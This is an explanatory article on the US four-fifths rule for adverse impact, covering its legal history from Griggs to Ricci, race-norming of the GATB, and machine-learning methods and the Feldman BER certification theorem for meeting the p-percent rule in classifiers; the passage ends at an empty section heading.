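# Enforcing the four-fifths rule in classifiers: feature repair, the p-percent rule and their cost in accuracy

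## The four-fifths rule and how it is stated for a classifier

The four-fifths rule, also called the 80% rule, is a rule of thumb from US employment law for judging whether a hiring or promotion procedure disadvantages one group. An investigator calculates the share of each group's applicants who succeed (the selection rate), then divides the lower rate by the higher to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, the regulators' term for a substantial gap in selection rates that works against a race, sex or ethnic group.

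Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 to regulate selection methods such as written tests, interviews and diploma requirements. From 2014, computer scientists used it as a numerical target for classifiers, which are programs that learn from past records to give a yes-or-no answer about a person. They generalised the 80% to any percentage p, built methods for reaching it, and measured how much each method reduced accuracy.

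### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination on grounds of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A worker can bring two kinds of claim under it. In a disparate treatment claim, the worker alleges that the employer treated people differently because of a protected attribute, and must prove a discriminatory intent or motive. In a disparate impact claim, the worker challenges a practice that is neutral on its face but harms a protected group more than others, and does not have to prove intent.

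Disparate-impact claims date from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. It ended that policy in 1965 but began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests for a job in any department except Labor. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. White employees hired before the diploma requirement continued to do the same jobs satisfactorily.

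The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind the diploma and test requirements, and the Court of Appeals ruled for the company on that basis. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation". Under its test of business necessity, an employer may not keep a requirement that excludes Black applicants unless it can show that the requirement relates to job performance. The Court also said that Congress did not guarantee anyone a job regardless of qualifications and that it outlawed discriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority, a limit that later critics of numerical targets rely on.

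A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows, usually with statistics, that it shuts out a protected group at a substantially higher rate.
2. The employer justifies the practice as a business necessity. Normally this means validation, a study showing that results on the test go together with performance on the job.
3. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, another procedure that would serve the employer's legitimate interest with less effect on the group.

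The justices disagreed in 1988 about whether the employer must prove necessity at the second step or only produce some evidence of it. Congress put the burden of proof on the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step. A low impact ratio opens a case, but the parties must still argue the other two steps. An employer who raises a low ratio by considering applicants' race in its decisions may also face a disparate-treatment claim, the conflict central to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

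### Where the 80% came from

The four-fifths figure comes from California, where the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission appointed a Technical Advisory Committee on Testing in 1971. The committee had 32 professionals, according to *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009). The commission published the committee's guidelines in October 1972. The key passage survives in a brief that the American Psychological Association's division of industrial psychologists (Division 14) filed with the Supreme Court a few years later, in a dispute over a written test for police recruits in Washington, D.C.

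California's definition of adverse effect had two parts. The difference between the groups' rejection rates had to be statistically significant at the .05 level, which means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty. But if the protected group's acceptance rate was at least 80% of the other group's, there was no adverse effect "by definition", even if the difference was statistically significant. The 80% line therefore started out as protection for employers. The definition includes no argument for choosing 80% over, say, 75% or 90%.

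According to the brief, psychologists wanted a fixed threshold so that employers would know which procedures to study first. Employers had a legal duty to validate a procedure only if it had a substantial adverse impact, and validation was slow and expensive. APA Division 14 estimated that between 200 and 300 people in the country were both qualified and available to do the work.

By the end of 1976 the federal agencies used two sets of guidelines on employment tests. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice in issuing a single set, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under section 4D of the EEOC's codified text (2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest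 group's rate, but generally not if it is above. This main test drops California's requirement of statistical significance, and the 80% line could now be used against employers as well as in their defense. The EEOC voted in December 2026 to rescind its selection standards, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

The agencies gave their reasons for the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Some employers and professionals had wanted a significance test instead, while some civil rights groups had objected that the rule allowed some unlawful discrimination. The agencies rejected both positions, mainly because most employers do not hire or promote enough people into any one job for significance testing to be very useful. A rough calculation supports this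 reasoning. If an employer selects 20% of one group and 15% of another, the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below four-fifths, but the usual test reaches the .05 level only with about 440 applicants in each group.

### Small samples, large samples and the courts

In March 1979 the agencies added an official commentary, the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*. In one of its worked examples, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the other groups' rates by the white rate, which is the highest, gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and only the last indicates adverse impact. An employer makes one such comparison for race and ethnicity and another for sex, but need not check combinations such as Black women. The comparisons generally exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant labor force.

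In several of the examples, the ratio should not decide the matter. In one, an employer hires three of 20 male applicants and one of 10 female applicants. The rates are 15% and 10%, for a ratio of 0.67, but the agencies would not ask for validation based on only four hires. In another, the employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate (20%) would have been higher than the white rate (18.75%). The agencies do not treat a result that one hire can reverse as evidence of adverse impact unless the pattern continues over time.

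The agencies can also find adverse impact when the ratio is above four-fifths. Suppose that a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people nationally and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94, well above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. Under Section 4D, smaller differences can amount to adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. The section also allows for unusual applicant pools. An employer that recruits widely among a minority group may attract more candidates who fail, while an employer with a bad reputation may discourage members of that group from applying, which would make its ratio misleadingly high.

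The Supreme Court has never adopted the rule as a legal test. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Court extended disparate-impact claims to promotions that rest on a supervisor's personal judgment. Justice O'Connor, writing for a plurality, noted that the Court had never framed the required disparity in terms of "any rigid mathematical formula". She added in a footnote that scholars had criticised the four-fifths rule on technical grounds and that lower courts had used it only as a rule of thumb. She was equally reluctant to adopt the main alternative, a fixed number of standard deviations, and preferred to judge statistics case by case. Three justices disagreed sharply with the plurality about burdens of proof but accepted its account of the disparity a plaintiff has to show.

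### Classifiers, features and decision boundaries

A classifier is trained on records of people. Each record has a list of features, x, such as age and years of education, and a label, y, which is the recorded outcome. For a hiring tool, the label might be whether an earlier employee got a good appraisal. In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training searches for the weights whose predictions agree best with the labels. For a new person, the classifier computes the same weighted sum. The decision boundary is the set of feature combinations for which this sum is zero, and the sum serves as a signed distance, d(x), from that boundary. People with d(x) ≥ 0 get the favorable decision and everyone else gets the unfavorable one.

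A classifier can produce different outcomes for different groups even when the protected attribute, written z, is not among its features. Duke Power's diploma requirement, for example, did not mention race. If the weights favor a feature that is more common in one group, more members of that group will fall on the favorable side of the boundary. If the labels record past discrimination, training will tend to pick out the features that reproduce it.

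### The p-percent rule

Let z = 0 mark the group with the lower selection rate in the data and z = 1 the group with the higher rate, and let r0 and r1 be the shares of the two groups for whom d(x) ≥ 0. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, state the p-percent rule as

min(r0/r1, r1/r0) ≥ p/100

Setting p = 80 gives the four-fifths rule, and p = 100 requires equal rates. Taking the smaller of the two fractions makes the rule symmetrical, so it still applies when a correction overshoots and the group that had the lower rate ends up with the higher one.

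Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, had divided the minority group's selection rate by the majority's and defined disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less. If a classifier selects 40% of the minority and 20% of the majority, their ratio is 2 and there is no disparate impact. Under the p-percent rule, which is symmetrical, the ratio is 0.5 and the classifier fails. The Guidelines are closer to the p-percent rule, because they compare every group with the group that has the highest rate. A ratio of exactly 0.8 is disparate impact under Feldman and colleagues' definition, but it satisfies the p-percent rule and passes in the agencies' own example.

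Both definitions keep the arithmetic of section 4D but leave out its qualifications. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not account for statistical significance or any population beyond the dataset. Neither formula includes the label y, so a classifier could choose well among men and at random among women and still score a perfect 1. Zafar and colleagues defend the rule mainly for cases where the labels carry past bias. Where someone can check which past decisions were right, they think a low ratio may have a good explanation and other measures may be more suitable.

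A common alternative to the ratio is the difference, r1 − r0, which equals r1 × (1 − r0/r1). At a ratio of 0.8, the difference is therefore one fifth of the higher rate, which is 18 percentage points if the classifier selects 90% of the better-off group and 2 points if it selects 10%. The four-fifths rule thus allows a smaller difference when favorable decisions are rarer. The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. In the arrest-record example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.94 and the ratio of rejection rates, 4% to 10%, is 0.4, but the difference is 6 points either way.

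Zafar and colleagues report similar results under both measures, and they treat a falling difference as equivalent to a rising ratio. The two are equivalent when r1 is fixed, but not in general, because halving both rates halves the difference and leaves the ratio unchanged.

### A worked example: the Adult data

Much of the work on these methods uses the public Adult income dataset. Zafar and colleagues' version has 45,222 people with 14 features each, and the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The dataset contains no hiring decisions, so researchers treat the higher income as the favorable outcome. Of the 30,527 men, 9,539 earn more than $50,000, as do 1,669 of the 14,695 women. A classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would therefore select 31.2% of the men and 11.4% of the women. Its impact ratio would be 0.36, less than half the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths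 rule.

One way to reach a ratio of 0.8 is to keep the men's selection rate at 31.2% and raise the women's to four-fifths of that, or 25.0%. This selects 3,674 women, 2,005 more than before. Another way is to keep the women's rate at 11.4% and lower the men's to 14.2%, which is 11.4% divided by 0.8. This selects 4,333 men, 5,206 fewer than before. A third way is to keep the total number of favorable decisions at 11,208 and move 1,448 of them from men to women.

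| | Women selected | Men selected | r0 | r1 | Ratio r0/r1 | Difference r1 − r0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels as recorded | 1,669 | 9,539 | 11.4% | 31.2% | 0.36 | 19.9 points |
| More women | 3,674 | 9,539 | 25.0% | 31.2% | 0.80 | 6.2 points |
| Fewer men | 1,669 | 4,333 | 11.4% | 14.2% | 0.80 | 2.8 points |
| Equal exchange | 3,117 | 8,091 | 21.2% | 26.5% | 0.80 | 5.3 points |

All three pass with the same score, but selecting more women produces 13,213 favorable decisions, while selecting fewer men produces 6,002 and leaves no woman better off. The difference between the selection rates does separate the cases, but it gives the best score to the one in which 5,206 men lose a favorable decision and nobody gains one. Judging a correction therefore requires both groups' selection rates, before and after.

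When Zafar and colleagues trained classifiers on the Adult data to meet higher values of p, the classifiers gave fewer men and more women favorable decisions. They ran the same procedure on records of 41,188 bank clients to predict whether each client took out a term deposit, with being aged between 25 and 60 as the protected attribute. This time the ratio rose only because clients outside that age range, who had the higher selection rate, lost favorable decisions. Accuracy fell less this way, but Zafar and colleagues considered it a problem for the bank, which would presumably rather find new subscribers than lose existing customers.

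## Earlier ways of equalising selection rates, 1981 to 2013

The methods that computer scientists built from 2014 had two sets of predecessors. In the 1980s, US public employment offices ranked job seekers' aptitude test scores within racial groups, which gave each group about the same chance of a job referral. Congress banned the practice in 1991. From 2008, researchers in data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of records, developed ways to detect unequal selection rates in past decisions and reduce them in classifiers.

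### Percentiles within each racial group

The US Employment Service, part of the Labor Department, supports the state offices that match job seekers with employers. For decades those offices had used versions of its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), each with its own passing scores, for about 450 occupations. In 1981 the Service began encouraging a few states to use the GATB for all jobs and to rank applicants by score, according to a 1991 notice reprinted in the Department's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999). Supporters argued that a test that predicts performance in one job usually predicts it in others.

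Ranking by raw score would have produced very low impact ratios. According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. A gap of one standard deviation means that the average Black applicant scored higher than only about 16% of white applicants.

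The Service responded with within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989) describes the steps. An office combined an applicant's raw scores into five scores, one for each job family, that weighted cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor abilities differently. It then converted each score into a percentile using separate tables for Black, Hispanic and all other applicants. The percentile ranked the applicant against workers of the same group who had taken the test in earlier studies. Offices referred applicants in order of percentile, and employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group. In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both had a percentile of 70. According to Gottfredson, a raw score of 300 for many skilled jobs became a percentile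 of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else.

Within-group percentiles equalise selection rates because 10% of any group scores above its own 90th percentile. At any percentile cutoff t, a share 1 − t/100 of each group passes, so the impact ratio is 1. This holds only if the applicants resemble the workers whose scores were used to build the percentile tables. When a committee of the National Academy of Sciences applied the method to workers in 72 jobs, with a cutoff that accepted half of the nonminority workers, the median acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%.

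By 1989, 40 states had introduced the system in at least one local office (National Academies, *The VG-GATB Program*). Around the time the practice ended, about 30 state agencies were giving the test to some 600,000 applicants a year (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*).

### The National Academy of Sciences study

In 1986 the Justice Department challenged within-group scoring as discrimination against white applicants. Its civil rights chief, Wm. Bradford Reynolds, held that the Constitution forbids racial classifications whether their purpose is harmful or benign (National Academies, *Issues in Equity and Law*). The challenge shocked some employers, who had understood that the system would protect them from discrimination claims. The Justice and Labor Departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding the system until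 the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

The Academy's committee compared two meanings of a fair test. A test is fair in prediction if people with the same score go on to perform equally well, whatever their group. It is fair in selection if equally good workers have the same chance of passing. When groups differ in their scores and performance, an imperfect test cannot meet both standards. The committee illustrated the conflict with 136 carpenters who had taken the GATB and whose supervisors had rated their work:

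| | Good workers who passed | Good workers who failed | Poor workers who passed | Poor workers who failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (91) | 60 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Black (45) | 8 | 8 | 5 | 24 |

The test passed 76% of the white carpenters and 29% of the Black carpenters, for an impact ratio of 0.38. Among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters were poor workers, so the test overestimated the Black carpenters. But it also failed half of the good Black carpenters and only 15% of the good white ones. The committee stressed that such errors affect low scorers of every race, but judged it unfair that they affect a group with a lower average score more heavily.

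It then estimated how much equal referral rates would reduce the benefit of testing. In its main model, the average minority score is 0.9 standard deviations below the majority's, and an office refers 20% of majority applicants. The office refers 4% of minority applicants if it ranks by raw score and 20% if it ranks within groups. Switching to within-group ranking lowers the correlation between applicants' rank and later job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. The expected gain in performance from using a test is roughly proportional to this correlation, so raising the impact ratio from 0.2 to 1 reduces the gain by about a tenth. In a second model, where the test overestimates minority workers' performance, the correlation falls from 0.23 to 0.18, about a fifth. The loss matters more to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates per opening than to one with three.

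The loss was small partly because the GATB was a weak predictor, with an average correlation of about 0.3 with performance after statistical corrections. The committee also offered a rule that adjusts scores less when the test is a better predictor. It adds (1 − r²)m to each minority score, where m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the test's correlation with performance. The rule removes 91% of the gap at r = 0.3 but would remove 19% at r = 0.9.

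The committee recommended continuing the adjustments but called it deceptive to give applicants percentiles without telling them about the separate tables. It also proposed referring everyone who qualified under either ranking. In its example, an employer asks for four candidates. Ranking by raw scores selects three white candidates and one Black candidate, while ranking by within-group scores selects one white and three Black. The combined list has six people.

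The committee rejected another approach, which changed the test instead of the scores. After a lawsuit by the Golden Rule Insurance Company, Illinois agreed to build its licensing exams for insurance agents from the questions with the smallest gaps between Black and white examinees. Over three years, the overall gap shrank only modestly. The smallest gaps are on very easy and very hard questions, and the settlement also excluded the very hard ones.

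Gottfredson, a critic of the practice, argued that the committee had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. The adjustment raised the score of every Black and Hispanic applicant, although the errors it was meant to correct affected low scorers of all races. It also helped higher-scoring minority applicants most, because offices still worked down from the top of the list. Gottfredson estimated that an adjustment would let six more good Black carpenters pass, but also 12 more poor ones. Poor workers would then make up 17 of the 31 Black carpenters who passed. Both sides' percentages rest on only 45 Black carpenters and an arbitrary line between good and poor work, but whatever the exact numbers, lowering the passing score for one group admits more of both its good and its poor workers.

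### The ban on adjusting scores

In 1991 the House Judiciary Committee voted down a proposal to ban score adjustments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*, but a ban became law that November as part of a larger civil rights bill. Gottfredson writes that the bill's sponsors accepted the ban because opponents were calling the bill a quota bill.

Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)) prohibits employers and employment agencies from taking a person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin into account to adjust scores on employment-related tests, set different cutoffs or change the results in any other way. The ban covers tests used to select or refer people for jobs or promotions, and it has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group. Much later, lawyers took up the question of whether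 it also covers a classifier's scores.

The U.S. Department of Labor ended within-group scoring in December 1991 but let states continue to use the GATB without it. Most stopped using the test for referrals because the unadjusted scores exposed them to disparate-impact claims. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 had written those claims into Title VII and also banned adjusting scores by group. Employers were therefore still liable for unjustified gaps in test results but could no longer close them that way.

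### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

New Haven, Connecticut, tried to avoid that liability by discarding its exam results, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters took the city's exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates passed, giving impact ratios of 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. On the captain exam, the ratio was 0.59 for both groups. The city charter limited each promotion to the top three scorers, and all 10 candidates eligible for the vacant lieutenant posts were white.

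Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city discarded the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the test sued for disparate treatment. The Court ruled for them five to four. The majority held that before an employer takes a race-based action to avoid a disparate-impact claim, it must have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose such a claim.

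Nobody disputed that the pass rates were unequal enough to open a disparate-impact case. But the city would have lost that case only if the exams were not job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less effect on minority candidates. The majority found no strong evidence of either. The city had paid $100,000 to a consultant, who developed the exams after interviewing officers, accompanying them on duty and deliberately including extra minority firefighters in the study of the jobs. The city also suggested that it could have read the top-three rule differently to make more minority candidates eligible, but the majority answered that this would have violated the 1991 ban on altering test results by race.

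An impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore not enough by itself to justify discarding a test's results.

### Searching past decisions for discrimination

Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, computer scientists in Pisa, started work on discrimination-aware data mining in 2008. Their method searches records of past decisions for rules that link a group, in some context, with an unfavorable outcome, and then measures how much worse the group does.

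Suppose a bank has 200 loan applicants from one district. It refuses 40 of the 100 foreign workers and 10 of the 100 other applicants, or 25% overall. The extended lift is the foreign workers' refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate, which is 40% / 25% = 1.6. The selection lift divides by the other applicants' refusal rate instead, which gives 40% / 10% = 4. The impact ratio is the foreign workers' approval rate divided by the other applicants' approval rate, which is 60% / 90%, or about 0.67. An analyst chooses a threshold for one of these measures, and the software lists every rule that exceeds it.

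The method searches within contexts such as a district, so it can find unequal treatment that disappears in an overall average. With outside data on who lives where, it can also flag a rule that mentions only a postcode. Feldman and colleagues credit the three with studying the 80% rule as one of a larger class of measures. But the method only finds suspicious patterns in past decisions and does not produce a classifier that avoids repeating them.

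### Relabelling, reweighing and preferential sampling

From 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders worked on altering the training data before a classifier learned from it. They measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' selection rates, r1 − r0.

In a hypothetical set of 100 training records from a company's past hiring, 10 of the 40 women and 30 of the 60 men have the favorable label. The selection rates are 25% and 50%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. If sex and label were independent, both rates would equal the overall rate of 40%, and 16 women and 24 men would have the favorable label.

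Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders called massaging, reaches those numbers by changing labels. A preliminary model ranks everyone by how likely they are to have the favorable label. The method then gives the favorable label to the six highest-ranked women without it and removes it from the six lowest-ranked men who have it, so the total number of favorable labels stays at 40. In general, the number of labels changed in each group is (r1 − r0) × n0 × n1 / n, where n0 and n1 are the sizes of the groups and n is their sum.

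Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for each combination of group and label is

weight(z, y) = P(z) × P(y) / P(z, y)

which is the number of records expected under independence divided by the actual number:

| Group and label | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, favorable | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Women, unfavorable | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
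| Men, favorable | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Men, unfavorable | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |

A mistake on a woman with the favorable label now counts twice as much in training as a mistake on a man with it. For training programs that cannot use weights, preferential sampling reaches the expected numbers by copying some records and dropping others, choosing the people closest to the line between favorable and unfavorable. It would copy the records of the six lowest-ranked women with the favorable label and drop those of the six highest-ranked women without it. For men, it would drop favorable records and copy unfavorable ones.

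Balancing the training data does not guarantee that a classifier will select groups at equal rates. Suppose that more years of full-time work predict the favorable label among both women and men, and that men have worked full-time for longer on average. After reweighing, a classifier can still learn to favor people with more years of full-time work, and so select men at a higher rate.

All three techniques tend to reduce measured accuracy, a trade-off that Calders and colleagues formalised. A classifier that reproduced the relabelled data perfectly would differ from the original labels in 12 of 100 cases, giving 88% accuracy. Feldman and colleagues point out that this loss may be desirable if the original accuracy came from reproducing discriminatory decisions.

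### A penalty during training

Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues (2012) left the data alone and changed the goal of training. An ordinary classifier minimises its prediction error. Theirs minimises

prediction error + η × I(ŷ; z) + a standard penalty on large weights

where ŷ is the predicted decision and η sets how much fairness counts. I(ŷ; z) is the mutual information between decision and group, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other:

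I(ŷ; z) = Σ P(ŷ, z) × ln [P(ŷ, z) / (P(ŷ) × P(z))]

The sum runs over the four combinations of decision and group. Each fraction is the inverse of the corresponding reweighing weight, so both methods are meant to make the decision independent of the group. The mutual information is zero when both groups have the same selection rate, and would be about 0.03 for a classifier that reproduced the hiring labels above. Raising η reduces the disparity, but Kamishima and colleagues found that it also reduces accuracy.

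The penalty does not correspond to any fixed impact ratio. Selection rates of 8% and 10% give an impact ratio of 0.8, as do rates of 72% and 90%. For two groups of equal size, however, the mutual information is about 0.0006 in the first case and about 0.027 in the second, more than 40 times as much. A user who wants to reach four-fifths therefore has to try different values of η and check the result. The classifier also has separate weights for each group, so using it requires each person's protected attribute.

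### Learned fair representations

Richard Zemel and colleagues (2013) replaced people's features with new ones designed to hide the protected attribute. They built on work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who had defined individual fairness as giving similar people similar decisions. That definition requires a measure of how similar two people are, which Dwork and colleagues assumed someone would supply.

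Zemel and colleagues' program learns a small set of prototypes, which are points in the space of features. It describes each person by K numbers that add up to 1, one for each prototype, and gives the nearest prototypes the largest numbers. Training looks for prototypes that keep three quantities low:

- the difference between the two groups' average numbers, added up over the prototypes
- the error in reconstructing people's original features from their numbers
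- the error in predicting the label.

The prediction is a weighted sum of a person's K numbers. If the groups have the same average on every prototype, their average predictions are also the same, whatever the weights.

But equal averages do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose every woman has a prediction of 0.5, while half the men have 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both averages are 0.5, but a cutoff of 0.6 selects half the men and no women. Feldman and colleagues considered the group measure similar in spirit to their own but noted that it does not match the legal definition.

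### The ratio and the guarantee

The same mismatch affected most of the earlier methods. Kamiran and Calders also used the difference in selection rates, which can be small even when the impact ratio is low. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini studied the ratio, but used it to examine past decisions.

The methods also could not show that a dataset was safe for every classifier. Reweighing and relabelling leave the features unchanged, so if one feature reveals a person's sex, another company could train a classifier on the same data that relies on that feature and selects almost no women. Zemel and colleagues' representation changes the features, but the example with the cutoff of 0.6 shows that a low ratio is possible even when the groups' averages match exactly. Anyone who trained a new classifier, or used the data to predict a different outcome, had to measure the selection rates again.

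## Certifying that a dataset cannot produce disparate impact, 2014 to 2015

Feldman and colleagues proposed testing the dataset once rather than testing each classifier. An auditor would measure how well the features predict the protected attribute. If they predict it poorly enough, the auditor could certify that no classifier using only those features would have disparate impact, meaning an impact ratio of 0.8 or less. The theorem behind the proposal holds for any single classifier whose selection rate is known. It does not by itself cover every classifier, and papers from 2017 onward worked out what else is needed.

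### An auditor who cannot see the algorithm

The paper uses two characters, Alice and Bob, to explain the problem. Alice, an employer, uses an algorithm to decide whom to hire. Bob has to check whether the algorithm exposes her to a disparate-impact claim, but he cannot inspect it, because Alice keeps it secret or nobody could explain it clearly in court. He has the applicants' features and knows which group each applicant belongs to. Alice says her algorithm uses only the features.

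Such an algorithm can favor a group only through some pattern in the features that is more common in that group, and anyone who knew the pattern could use it to guess people's group. So if Bob cannot guess the group from the features better than chance, Alice's algorithm cannot favor a group. Feldman and colleagues say this certification does not depend on Alice's intentions. That is true if she uses features that stand in for the protected attribute, but not if she secretly uses the attribute itself, which can produce any impact ratio even when the other features don't help predict the group.

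Bob needs a measure of how well a predictor guesses the group. The ordinary error rate is misleading when the groups differ in size. If 90% of applicants are men, a predictor that always guesses "man" is wrong only 10% of the time, although it has learned nothing. Feldman and colleagues therefore use the balanced error rate (BER), which averages the error rates within the two groups:

BER = [P(guess 1 | z = 0) + P(guess 0 | z = 1)] / 2

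A predictor that always guesses "man" misclassifies every woman and no men, so its BER is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A perfect predictor has a BER of 0.

### The theorem

Take any classifier with selection rates r0 and r1, and read each decision as a guess about the person's group: "selected" means z = 1 and "rejected" means z = 0. The guess is wrong for the selected members of group 0, a share r0, and for the rejected members of group 1, a share 1 − r1. Therefore

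BER = (r0 + 1 − r1) / 2 = 1/2 − (r1 − r0) / 2

The larger the difference in selection rates, the better the decisions reveal the group. Now suppose that the impact ratio r0/r1 is 0.8 or less. Then r1 is at least 1.25 × r0, so the difference r1 − r0 is at least r0/4, and

BER ≤ 1/2 − r0/8

For an impact ratio of τ instead of 0.8, the right-hand side becomes 1/2 − (r0/2) × (1/τ − 1).

In the New Haven exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, 15 of the 50 Black and Hispanic candidates passed (30%), as did 41 of the 68 white candidates (60%), for an impact ratio of 0.50. With r0 = 0.3, the theorem's threshold is 1/2 − 0.3/8 = 0.4625. If we guess that everyone who passed is white and everyone who failed is Black or Hispanic, we are wrong for 30% of the Black and Hispanic candidates and 40% of the white ones. The BER is therefore 0.35, well below the threshold, as the theorem implies.

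An auditor uses the theorem in reverse. If the best possible predictor of the group has a BER above 0.4625, then no classifier that selects 30% of group 0 can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or less, because such a classifier's decisions would predict the group with a BER of 0.4625 or lower.

Feldman and colleagues also state the converse, that predictable data always allow disparate impact. Take a predictor with a BER of at most ε and select everyone it places in group 1. Rearranging the formula for BER gives r1 ≥ r0 + 1 − 2ε, so

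r0/r1 ≤ r0 / (r0 + 1 − 2ε)

If ε is 0.4625 and the rule selects 30% of group 0, the ratio is at most 0.3/0.375 = 0.8. But the rule might select a different share. Suppose the only feature is a license that 60% of group 0 and 67.5% of group 1 hold. The best predictor has a BER of exactly 0.4625, yet selecting license holders gives a ratio of 0.89. Selecting people without a license favors group 0, but the lower rate is still 0.81 of the higher, so no rule based on the license breaks the four-fifths rule.

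The converse is therefore correct only if r0 is the selection rate of the rule that the auditor builds from the predictor. del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, restated the theorem in this form, using each classifier's own rate. The rate does not matter for very predictable data. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that a BER of ε or less always gives an impact ratio of 2ε or less, so a predictor with a BER of 0.4 is enough to show that disparate impact is possible. A BER between 0.4 and the theorem's threshold suggests that disparate impact is possible but does not prove it.

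### The certification procedure

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a predictor of the protected attribute on the other features, aiming for the lowest BER, and measure its BER.
2. Estimate r0 from the data and calculate the threshold, 1/2 − r0/8.
3. Certify the data if the BER is above the threshold.

For the first step, Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary with a wide margin on either side and penalises records that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. They weight the penalties so that each group counts for half of the total. If one group has 800 people and the other has 200, each record in the smaller group counts four times as much. The machine minimises these penalties instead of the BER because finding the lowest BER is computationally intractable.

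If r0 is uncertain, the auditor uses the lowest plausible value, which gives the highest and therefore strictest threshold. The threshold is never far from chance. It is about 0.486 in the Adult data, where about 11% of women have the favorable label.

### The test on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues tested the procedure on three datasets, each with a different protected attribute: race in the Ricci exam results, age (above or below 25) in German credit records, and sex in the Adult income data. For each dataset, they made 20 altered versions, changing the features by varying amounts to make the groups look more alike. On the original and each altered version, they trained three classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes), once to predict the protected attribute and once to predict the label. They then compared the BER of the first prediction with the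 impact ratio of the second.

No version combined a BER above its threshold with an impact ratio far below 0.8. A few points fell just short of 0.8, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating r0. Below the threshold, many classifiers still had ratios above 0.8. This does not contradict the theorem, since a dataset fails if even one classifier could have disparate impact, and each failing dataset did have at least one classifier with a ratio near or below 0.8. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction and places disparate impact above the threshold. The theorem and the caption to the results agree that a high BER is the safe side.)

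The experiment is a mild test of a claim about every classifier, because Feldman and colleagues trained theirs to predict income, credit standing or exam success and did not search for the one with the lowest impact ratio. They also left out every feature without a natural order, such as the Adult data's relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A certificate for the remaining features would not cover an employer who used the full dataset.

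On several altered versions of the Adult data, naive Bayes predicted sex with a BER of 0.5, no better than chance, while the impact ratio for income kept improving from one version to the next. If the features had revealed nothing about sex, men and women would have had the same selection rate in every version. The income classifier must have been using some difference between them that the sex predictor missed.

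### Low selection rates

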